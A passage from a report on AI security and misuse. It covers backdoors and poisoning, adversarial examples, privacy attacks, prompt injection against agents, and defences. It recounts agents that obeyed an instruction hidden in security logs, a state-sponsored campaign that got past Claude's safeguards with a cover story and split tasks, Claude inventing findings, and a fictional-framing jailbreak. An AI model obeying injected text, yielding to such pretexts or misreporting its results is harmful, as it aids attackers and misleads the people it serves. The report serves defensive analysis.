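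A hospital that buys a finished model can do even less, because it never sees the training data. Backdoors can survive both further training on the buyer's own data and additional safety training. Even in principle, no one can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring pattern in the data without making some assumption about the attack.

Documented poisoning attacks outside the laboratory are rare, since attackers seldom have access to the training process. Vassilev and colleagues list three. Users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, within 24 hours of its release in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and others fed altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them, which gave outsiders access they would normally lack.

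### Small changes that alter the answer

Evasion attacks change a trained model's input without changing the model. The best-studied kind uses adversarial examples. Suppose a model *f* gives the right answer *y* for an input *x*, such as a photograph of a label. The loss *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) measures how wrong the model's output is. An adversarial example is an altered input *x* + *δ* whose small change *δ*, with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*, raises the loss enough to change the model's answer. The norm ‖*δ*‖ measures the size of the change, and *ε* is the largest size the attacker may use. Researchers often set *ε* so low that people wouldn't notice the difference.

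Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss. The attacker uses the same procedure to raise the loss, adjusting the input and keeping the parameters fixed.

Tiny changes to an image can have large effects on a model's output because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. Changing each value by 0.004, about one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, would be invisible. Random changes of this size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.015, but if an attacker matches the direction of every change to the sign of its weight, the changes add up and move the score by 6, nearly 400 times as much. Real models are more complicated, but the example shows why a system that copes well with random noise can still be vulnerable to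 an attacker.

Keeping the weights secret is only a partial defence. A black-box attacker can estimate which way to change an input by submitting slightly different versions of it. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. The attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real one. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between their answers.

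Defences against attacks have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences. They name three approaches that have held up better: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a network's behaviour, but it requires too much computation for large models.

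At each step, adversarial training searches for the most damaging allowed change to each example, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. It chooses parameters *θ* to minimise the average worst-case loss, max *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*), where the maximum runs over all changes with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*. The repeated searches require a lot of compute, and the resulting model usually does somewhat worse on ordinary inputs. It also resists only the kinds of change that the search tried.

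#### A guarantee, and its limits

Randomised smoothing can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of, provided that they are small enough. Instead of asking the model about one image, engineers make many copies, add random noise to each, and take the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Let *p*A be the probability of the most common answer and *p*B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than

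*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

can alter the winner. Here the size of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If *σ* = 0.5 and the robot reads "Ward 3" on 90% of the noisy copies and "Ward 8" on the other 10%, then *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

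The formula works because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and a small shift leaves the cloud covering mostly the same images. In the worst case, a shift of size *r* lowers the leader by *r*/*σ* standard deviations and raises the runner-up by the same amount. They start at 1.28 and −1.28, so they meet at zero when *r*/*σ* = 1.28, which again gives *r* = 0.64. Adding noise increases *σ*, but it also makes the images harder to classify, so *p*A falls.

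Cohen and colleagues achieved 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, for changes smaller than 0.5. This means that for 49% of the test images, the model gave the right answer and no change of that size could alter it. The result was impressive because other certified methods had failed altogether on this problem, but it left about half the images without a certified right answer.

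A radius of 0.64 is also very small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, which engineers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. An attacker who spread a change of that size evenly across the image would alter each value by less than half a brightness step. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes every value under it by 0.5 has a norm of about 17, roughly 27 times the radius, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes and a series of negative results about the method.

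The certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) exploits this by looking for altered images whose wrong answer has a certified radius of its own. The certificate is also statistical, because engineers can't calculate *p*A and *p*B exactly. They estimate them from a sample of noisy copies, with a small chance of error. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can only alter the image, so it offers no protection if someone poisoned the training data or can reach the robot's motors directly.

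### From the laboratory to the road

In a well-known physical attack, researchers fooled a model that classifies road signs by putting black and white stickers on the signs. People could still recognize the signs and might have taken the stickers for vandalism. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a model mistook for speed limit signs, and autonomous vehicles that swerved into oncoming lanes because of manipulated images.

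A sticker designed to fool a car's vision system has to keep working as the car approaches and the distance, angle and light change. Attackers therefore look for a pattern that succeeds on average over many simulated views. Because they can't control conditions such as the weather, they lose some of the advantage of choosing the exact input that is worst for the system.

Misleading a sign classifier is also easier than causing a crash. The classifier starts with a picture of a sign, but a car must first find the sign in a larger scene, and that step is harder to attack. The car may also compare successive frames, consult a map or use other sensors. Researchers therefore can't estimate how often a car would run a stop sign from a laboratory success rate against the classifier alone. But extra sensors don't fully protect the car. Vassilev and colleagues report that combining several types of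 data doesn't by itself make a model robust, and that researchers have attacked several types at once.

The real-world evasion attacks they document involve fraud and malicious software, not vehicles. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, which checks identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its system, mostly to claim unemployment benefits. People wore masks or held up pictures of someone else. American prosecutors say a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driving licences past the system as part of a $2.5 million fraud. In another study, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain and found about 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating an optimal change.

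Fraudsters had money to gain and found simple tricks that worked. Someone who wants to cause an accident at a junction can easily remove the stop sign, which would fool human drivers too. This may be one reason sticker attacks have stayed mostly in research, and it suggests that the immediate danger on the road is lower than the laboratory results imply. But a sticker can leave the sign looking normal to people, and the same pattern might work on every car that runs the same model.

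The laboratory results probably carry over better to the hospital, because the robot passes the same doors under the same lights every day and reads labels at a fixed distance. An attacker with access to the corridor could try one label after another until one worked.

### Extracting data and models

Some attackers want to learn something from a model without changing its behaviour. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they were trained on, so an unusually low loss suggests that the record was included. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, confirming that someone was among them would reveal their diagnosis. Other attacks recover the data itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and an attacker who supplies the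 right opening words can make them output a real person's email address or phone number. Larger models are generally more susceptible to this.

The main defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by one patient, and let *M* be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. The procedure has a privacy budget *b* if, for every set *S* of possible results,

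P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*ᵇ × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

With a budget of 0.1, including a patient can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so an attacker learns very little from seeing it. This worst-case guarantee holds for every patient and every way of analysing the result. But a budget this small makes results less accurate, so organisations often choose much larger ones. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release. At that budget, including a person could in principle make a result more than 300 million times as likely. The actual protection may be much better than this bound, but Vassilev and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate. They recommend auditing it by planting recognisable artificial records in the training data and checking whether an attacker can detect them.

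Differential privacy protects the people in the training data, but not the model. An attacker who sends enough queries can learn about the model's structure or train an imitation of it. Exact copying is impossible in general, but researchers have recovered previously unknown details of commercial language models, including one layer of parameters. Developers can limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious ones, though a patient attacker with enough money can evade both measures. A stolen model also helps with further attacks, because it gives a black-box attacker close to white-box access.

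### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because language models receive their operator's instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text. The attacker may never access the system directly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI model to approve it.

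The consequences are worse for agents because they can act on what they read. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a French report from a security conference, relates a case described by Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point. A company had assigned AI agents to search its security logs for signs of an attack. The attackers hid an instruction in their web traffic to stop recording activity from a certain address for ten minutes. The agents read the instruction in the logs and complied, and the attack went unnoticed. The story is second-hand and the company is anonymous, so it is weak evidence of how common such attacks are, but it clearly illustrates how attackers can use a security tool as an entry point.

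#### How often it works

The best public measurements come from contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. The agents were writing code, operating a computer or calling other software tools. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper is by a team from Gray Swan AI, which runs such contests, and other organisations including Meta.

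Even at a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker can succeed by trying many times. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success. At a rate of 8.5%, 27 attempts would have a 91% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and some targets are harder than others. The contest rates also come from people who were trying hard to break the agents, so they don't measure what proportion of ordinary web pages or emails would cause trouble.

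These models are no longer the newest. The organisers pass successful attacks to the developers and planned quarterly updates. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a public bug bounty that pays people to attack agents in the form companies deploy. That should be a more realistic test, since a finished product may have safeguards that the bare model lacks.

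Attackers have begun to target the components that agents use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security, which sells protection against such threats, analyzed more than 540,000 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Some were "skills", packages of instructions that teach an agent a task. Of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or a related manipulation, and 44% told agents to send data elsewhere. None of the flagged skills ran malicious code on installation, the behavior that traditional scanners look for.

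An injected instruction usually loses its effect when the conversation ends. But some assistants now keep a long-term memory, and an attacker who plants a false fact or instruction there may influence the assistant weeks later, in a conversation with someone else. According to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, security researchers have demonstrated this technique, but attackers don't yet use it widely. As with Tay, outsiders can change what the system has learned.

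#### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. This is still average-case testing, with old attacks in place of ordinary inputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attack methods chosen for each defence. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

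In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed an attack, tried it, scored the result and used the score to improve the next proposal. Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted material. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96% with the adaptive one. Of four separate filters that look for malicious text, three let through more than 90% of the attacks and the best let through 71%.

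Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had a large amount of computing power. In the filter tests, the attacker could also see the filter's suspicion rating for each attempt, which an outsider usually couldn't. Their results show that the defences can be broken, but not how often a typical criminal would succeed. However, they also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who had only limited information and feedback. On a selection of the test cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded in every case. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

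Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily make AI agents more robust. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which a larger collection of attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may consist mostly of one attack in slightly different words, so its size is a poor measure of the range of attacks it covers.

### Can good design contain the damage?

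David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. Language models have no such separation, because they predict the next token from all the text so far and nothing inside them marks one part as an instruction and another as data. Developers can train a model to prioritize the operator's text or put markers around everything else, but these measures only make the attack less likely to work.

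He presents this as a strong possibility, not a proof, and it applies to current models. A future design might separate the two kinds of text. Still, the results of Nasr and colleagues fit his view. All 12 defences they tested tried to make a model notice or ignore malicious text, and none was robust.

The reply, which David C himself endorses, is to assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and limit the harm it can do. The expected damage from an attack is *q* × *H*, where *q* is the chance that it succeeds and *H* is the harm it does if it succeeds. Filters and training reduce *q*, but an attacker can raise it again by making more attempts. Permissions reduce *H*, and because ordinary software enforces them outside the model, a hidden instruction cannot change them, however it is worded.

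One simple rule is that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. Anybody in the corridor can stick a label on a package, so the robot's model shouldn't be able to open the pharmacy records or unlock the drug cabinet while it is reading labels. The agents in Merveille's story broke this rule because they could stop security logging while reading strangers' text.

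A hospital could also divide the work between two models. The first reads the label and can only choose a ward from a fixed list of 12. The second controls the robot and receives only that choice. An attacker who writes on the label can therefore at most change which of the 12 wards the robot goes to.

But selecting the wrong destination may be enough to hurt a patient, and the hospital can't remove that power without making the labels useless. The hospital needs a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as a code computed with the pharmacy's secret key. Other tasks are harder to divide. An assistant that answers email from strangers has to read untrusted text and send messages, and often needs private information to write a useful reply. Removing any of these abilities would make it safer, but also much less useful. The main weakness of the reply is that the agents people most want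 often have the broadest permissions.

Even so, it is the stronger basis for deciding whether to use a system. A hospital can list what its robot can do and ask whether it could tolerate the worst item on the list, without guessing how clever an attacker might be. If it could not, David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool. An ordinary barcode scanner can read a ward number but cannot follow a written instruction.

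## Protection against malicious use

The hospital employee who uses the robot's model to plan an opioid theft needs correct delivery times, so a more reliable model helps the thief as much as it helps the pharmacist. Protecting the robot against forged labels doesn't stop the employee, because they have a real account and ask ordinary questions.

Harmful and harmless uses can look identical. A question about when the drug cabinet gets restocked could come from a thief or from the nurse who restocks it. The model does its job in both cases, and only the person's aim differs. (An attack that agents begin without instructions, like the one on Hugging Face, is an alignment failure instead.)

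Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, predicted three changes. The first was that AI would expand existing threats. If software does work that used to take skilled people, attacks become cheaper, and more people can carry them out against more targets. Their example is spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages written for a particular victim. Attackers used to choose between sending a few convincing messages and many crude ones, but AI lets them send many convincing ones.

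They also expected new threats, such as a swarm of thousands of tiny drones that no team of people could steer. Finally, they expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

Brundage and colleagues sorted these threats into digital, physical and political security. Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked videos, which mostly threaten privacy and public debate. Their idea of malicious use is wider than the one used here. It includes compromising someone else's AI system, so they list data poisoning and adversarial examples as digital threats alongside automated hacking. The narrower meaning is more useful for choosing a remedy because it separates manipulated systems, which engineers can repair, from models that work correctly while helping a thief.

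### How much harm does AI add?

Marginal risk is the harm that AI adds beyond what attackers could already do. To assess it, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers of large general-purpose models, recommends comparing a new model with the tools attackers already have, including existing models.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into hospital networks and 1% succeed, which gives 10 break-ins. With AI, they make 2,000 attempts and 1.4% succeed, which gives 28. If every break-in does the same damage, the marginal harm from AI is 18 break-ins. The extra attempts alone would have raised the total to 20, and the higher success rate alone would have raised it to 14, but the two effects multiply.

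Hospitals may also use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses. If this lowers the success rate of attacks to 0.4%, 2,000 attempts will produce only 8 break-ins, fewer than before anyone had AI. At a success rate of 0.5%, the number would be the same as before. A forecast will therefore overestimate break-ins if it assumes that only attackers have AI, and underestimate them if it assumes that every hospital can afford the best defences.

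A model's marginal risk also depends heavily on the baseline used. If each new model raises the number of successful attacks by 10% over its predecessor, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet after ten releases the number of attacks will be about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59). Comparing a model with its predecessors makes sense for a decision about one release, but measuring the effect of AI as a whole requires an estimate of how many attacks there would have been without it.

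A model's skill is only part of the risk, because many attacks require several steps and AI may help with only some of them. If an attack has four steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, it succeeds about 6% of the time. A model that makes one step certain doubles this to 12.5%. But if the attacker cannot obtain a necessary material, the attack fails even with perfect advice on the other three steps. This is one reason to expect AI to affect digital attacks sooner than physical ones, since a hacker can carry out nearly every step on a computer.

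### Digital attacks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

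The operators built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

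People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scanning to a break-in and deciding what data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimates, from the pace and volume of the activity, that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Outside security researchers objected that they couldn't check this because the company had not published indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses and file fingerprints) that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Even if the figure is right, it measures only the amount of work Claude did, and ten minutes choosing a good target may matter more than hours of scanning.

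Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools. Sceptics can reasonably conclude from this that the attack was less novel than it sounded, while Anthropic concludes that a group with fewer resources could now copy the method. These views are compatible, because an attack can use familiar techniques and still be new in how few people it requires. But the case provides little evidence about marginal risk, because a state-sponsored group can afford human hackers and nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations it would have broken into without Claude.

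#### Simulated networks

Controlled tests make it easier to see what a model can do without human help. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May it reported that a newer version of the model succeeded more often.

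With only ten attempts, the three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. They do show that the model can complete the chain, which is more important than the exact rate because a single failed step could have ended every attempt.

The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. In a real company, someone might notice the attack partway through and disconnect the machine. The test is therefore good evidence about poorly guarded networks but much weaker evidence about well-guarded ones.

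#### Attacks outside the laboratory

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that AI's invented results were still an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. A year later, Google described what it called the first cyberattack in which AI found and exploited a weakness without human intervention. Kumari explains in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* how the system, named exploit_agent, worked. It compared a program's code before and after a security update to work out what flaw the update had fixed, then built an attack for use against anyone who hadn't yet installed the update. Google found the system on a server that its operator had left exposed.

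Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that these tools trade stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. This fits the limits of the British simulation, which didn't penalise noisy attacks. It also goes against one of the 2018 predictions, at least for now, since noisy attacks should be easier to investigate.

Speed can make up for a lack of stealth if attackers finish before anyone responds. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that intruders at an internet provider reached subscriber records and planted web shells on three servers within 13 minutes. A web shell is a small program that lets an intruder run commands on a server. Microsoft linked the intrusion to CyberStrikeAI, one of several AI tools that attackers have used. The Hacker News' *Switzerland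 Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland has confirmed the first five attacks there that used AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure. These cases don't give a reliable success rate, because failed attacks are less likely to be noticed.

In November 2026, the FBI, the US federal police agency, warned that criminals had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for security testing, since at least August. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the FBI's assessment that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. If so, the number of attempted attacks should rise. But criminals still use stolen passwords and look for systems that nobody has updated, so familiar precautions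 remain useful.

The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) contains 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported attacks | 27 | 80 | 177 |
| AI did some of the attack work itself | 0 | 13 | 79 |
| Share | 0% | 16% | 45% |

The number of reports may have risen only because investigators have started looking for AI. The rising share is more informative, though striking cases of autonomous hacking are probably also more likely to be reported. The database lists 146 of the 289 cases as confirmed, and only 57 have two or more independent publishers. It also can't show how many of these attacks would have happened without AI. The digital evidence strongly supports the claim that AI does more of the attackers' work than it did two years ago, but the evidence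 that it has increased the total damage is much weaker.

### Physical harm

#### Biology

In biology, the fear is that AI could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Written tests of a model's knowledge can't show whether AI could do this, because laboratory work also depends on practical skill. Active Site, a biosecurity research organisation, therefore ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in mid-2025. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

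In the AI group, four of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better. An increase of six points would nearly double the novices' chance of success.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent virologists. It can't rule out a smaller effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps people who already have laboratory training and are stuck on one difficult step.

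The trial's date is a serious limitation because the models and people's experience of using them have changed since mid-2025. A newer model might be better at finding the mistake when a novice describes a failed experiment, or it might give better instructions that novices still can't carry out. Only another trial would show which, but that would take months, and developers may release new models in the meantime. NIST adds that realistic tests can be too dangerous or unethical to run, so researchers have to use safer tasks and argue that the results carry over.

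#### Drones

The evidence on AI-assisted drones comes mostly from wars. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones with software that keeps steering towards a target after the operator loses the radio link. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that drones capable of attacking without such a link had pursued retreating fighters in Libya, but it didn't establish whether any drone had chosen and struck a target by itself.

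Criminals and terrorists have also attacked people with drones, but public accounts generally describe human pilots and ordinary consumer models. Drones are therefore already dangerous without AI. AI could increase the danger by making drones harder to jam or by letting one person control many of them, and both would matter more to an attacker with few skilled pilots. Measuring the increase would require comparing the success rates of similar drones with and without AI, against similar defences. Armies have reasons to keep such figures secret, while manufacturers have an incentive to exaggerate them.

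Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that much of robotics had advanced less dramatically than other parts of AI. Physical attacks also require people to do more, such as buying equipment, transporting it and getting close to the target. Each of these steps gives the police a chance to intervene that they don't have when someone attacks a server from abroad.

### Where defenders can intervene

NIST's draft, AI 800-1, sets seven voluntary objectives for developers, from identifying possible misuse before training a model to publishing how they manage the risk. Its official standing is weak. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced this second draft in January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends with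 the close of that consultation. An overview by NIST (2026) lists AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 among its recent publications but omits 800-1, so it seems to have stalled as a draft. It also relied partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked five days after the draft came out.

The AI Safety Institute, which wrote the draft, has since changed its name twice. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the institute's successor, which will focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. So the government still works on misuse, and the draft remains a useful catalogue of safeguards even if it never becomes final.

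#### Training data and refusals

A developer can start by removing dangerous material from the training data, such as certain biological sequences. If the model never learns something, a prompt can't extract it. This works best for narrow subjects that few honest users need, and it works badly for hacking because the knowledge that helps a criminal exploit a flaw also helps a programmer repair it. Even in biology, a broad filter could make a model less useful to people who develop vaccines. A determined user may also supply the missing facts in a prompt.

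Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Refusals cost little to run and stop people who make little effort to get around them. But NIST calls such safeguards brittle, since a model that declines a request will often comply if the user rewords it or adds more text. This is the simplest form of jailbreak. GTG-1002 got past Claude's training by giving it a cover story and tasks that looked harmless.

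Refusals also harm legitimate security researchers. The hospital's own tester needs to forge a label to find out whether the robot will follow it. If a model refuses to help, the tester may miss the weakness and someone else may find it, while a criminal who is refused may try another model. Stricter refusals can therefore weaken the defence more than the attack, particularly in cybersecurity, where both sides use the same tools.

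#### Classifiers

Classifiers are separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Even if a user gets the main model to produce a harmful answer, that answer still has to pass the classifier. Developers can also improve a classifier without retraining the model.

Malicious use is hard to detect mainly because malicious requests are rare. Suppose a company receives ten million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Blocking every flagged request would frustrate thousands of people a day, and security researchers would be affected far more often than most because their work resembles an attack. NIST suggests using cheap automatic checks to find suspicious cases for people to review.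 This reduces mistakes, but it costs money and lets strangers read private conversations.

A classifier that looks at one request at a time is also unlikely to catch an attacker who splits the work across requests, as GTG-1002 did. Scanning a network and checking whether a password works are both routine tasks, and the pattern is visible only when the requests are viewed together.

#### Identity checks and tiered access

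If a request doesn't reveal the user's aim, information about the user might. Under tiered access, everyone can use the ordinary model, but to use its riskier abilities, people must show who they are and why they need them. The hospital's tester could then get attack code that the model would refuse to write for an anonymous account. GTG-1002's operators claimed to work for security firms, and checking with those firms might have exposed the lie.

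This is better than refusing everybody, but it favours people with recognised employers. An independent researcher, a student or a small clinic may struggle to prove a legitimate purpose, and some will be unwilling to hand over identity documents. Developers also gain the power to decide who counts as a researcher. NIST's draft suggests giving vetted outsiders access to models with fewer safeguards, promising not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith, and paying people who report flaws. These measures help researchers who test the AI model itself more than they help someone who wants to use the model to test a hospital's security.

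Identity checks can also fail to stop malicious users. A foreign intelligence service can set up a front company or steal a verified account. The opioid thief would pass without deception, as a real employee who needs to use the system.

#### Monitoring

Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, so it can catch attacks that no single request reveals. GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually exposed it. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and shared what it had learned with the authorities. A refusal, by contrast, only stops one answer and leaves the attacker free to continue elsewhere.

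But monitoring usually takes effect only after an attack has begun, and in this case some intruders had already got in. It also requires the developer to keep and examine records of what people do with the model, and these records may include patients' details or trade secrets. An attacker can make the pattern harder to see by spreading the work over several companies' models. NIST therefore recommends that developers share verified reports of misuse with one another.

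#### Defences at the target

Defences at the target work regardless of which AI model the attacker used, or whether they used one at all. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. A hospital can require two people to open a drug cabinet, which would hinder a thief even if a model had given them good answers.

The possible victims bear the cost, although they did nothing to create the risk and may have little money to spend. They also have less time than before. ETV Bharat reports that attackers can now turn a software update into a working attack within hours. A hospital often can't install an update that quickly, because it first has to check that the update won't interfere with its medical equipment. NIST has made attacks of this kind a focus of its work on AI and cybersecurity, and participants in one of its workshops warned that they may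 unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Automatic defences can respond sooner, but a false alarm might shut down a hospital system that doctors are using.

Several imperfect safeguards can work well together if they fail for different reasons. Four layers that each independently stop 80% of attempts let through only 0.16%. If the same attempts get past every layer, 20% still get through. GTG-1002's method worked because tasks that looked harmless could get past both refusals and classifiers. Requiring a second key for a drug cabinet adds more protection than another filter on the model's answers would, because a cover story that fools software doesn't unlock the cabinet.

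### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run a copy. A hospital can then use the model without sending patient records to another company, researchers can examine and modify it freely, and security testers can ask it about attacks without needing anyone's permission.

The same freedom removes most of the developer's safeguards.

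| Safeguard | If the developer hosts the model | If anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Limits what the model knows | Still helps, until someone trains it on the missing material |
| Refusals | Stop casual misuse | Users can train them away |
| Classifiers | Check requests and answers | Users can leave them out |
| Identity checks | Restrict the riskiest abilities | Don't apply to copies |
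| Monitoring | Reveals patterns of misuse | The developer has no records |
| Defences at the target | Work | Work |

NIST warns that once a model's weights are widely available, no one can do much to withdraw them or prevent people from modifying them. Theft has a similar effect, though on a smaller scale if the thief keeps the copy private. NIST's draft therefore advises developers not to build a model whose safety depends on keeping it secret unless they can adequately protect it from theft.

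Attackers already run models on their own machines. Kumari reports that exploit_agent was connected to both advanced models and locally hosted ones, so banning the operator's accounts would have left part of the system running. The connection alone doesn't show that the local models did the difficult work.

Supporters of open release can point out that a new model adds little risk if people can already download one that is nearly as capable. This comparison is correct for a single release, but many releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. The first developer to publish a model with a dangerous new ability accounts for most of the added risk, and later developers can say that the ability was already available. One country's rules can't fully prevent this. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, and the American government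 could assess the model but not recall it.

NIST's draft suggests releasing such models in stages. The developer first hosts the model, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later if the evidence is reassuring. The delay is a drawback for researchers and for hospitals that want their own copy, but it gives software companies time to fix the weaknesses that the model can find. The risk observed during this period will probably be lower than the eventual risk, because attackers will have more time after the release to improve the model and remove its safeguards. The draft therefore suggests that developers leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate before a release and the risk they anticipate in the real world, with a larger margin where the risk is more severe or less certain.

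## Risks that fit more than one area, and other ways to classify them

The spies who used Claude in 2025 told it that they worked for security firms, then had it break into other organisations. The false story defeated a safeguard, which is a failure of robustness, and the break-ins were malicious use. Many other cases also fit more than one area. The five below are checked against both tests from the start of the report. The intent test is whether anyone meant harm, and the target test is whether the AI system suffers the harm or causes it.

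### Five cases on the boundaries

#### A jailbreak that produces attack code

Suppose a criminal who can't program wants to break into a hospital's network. He asks a public chatbot to write the code, but it refuses. He then claims to be writing a thriller that needs realistic detail, and it writes the code.

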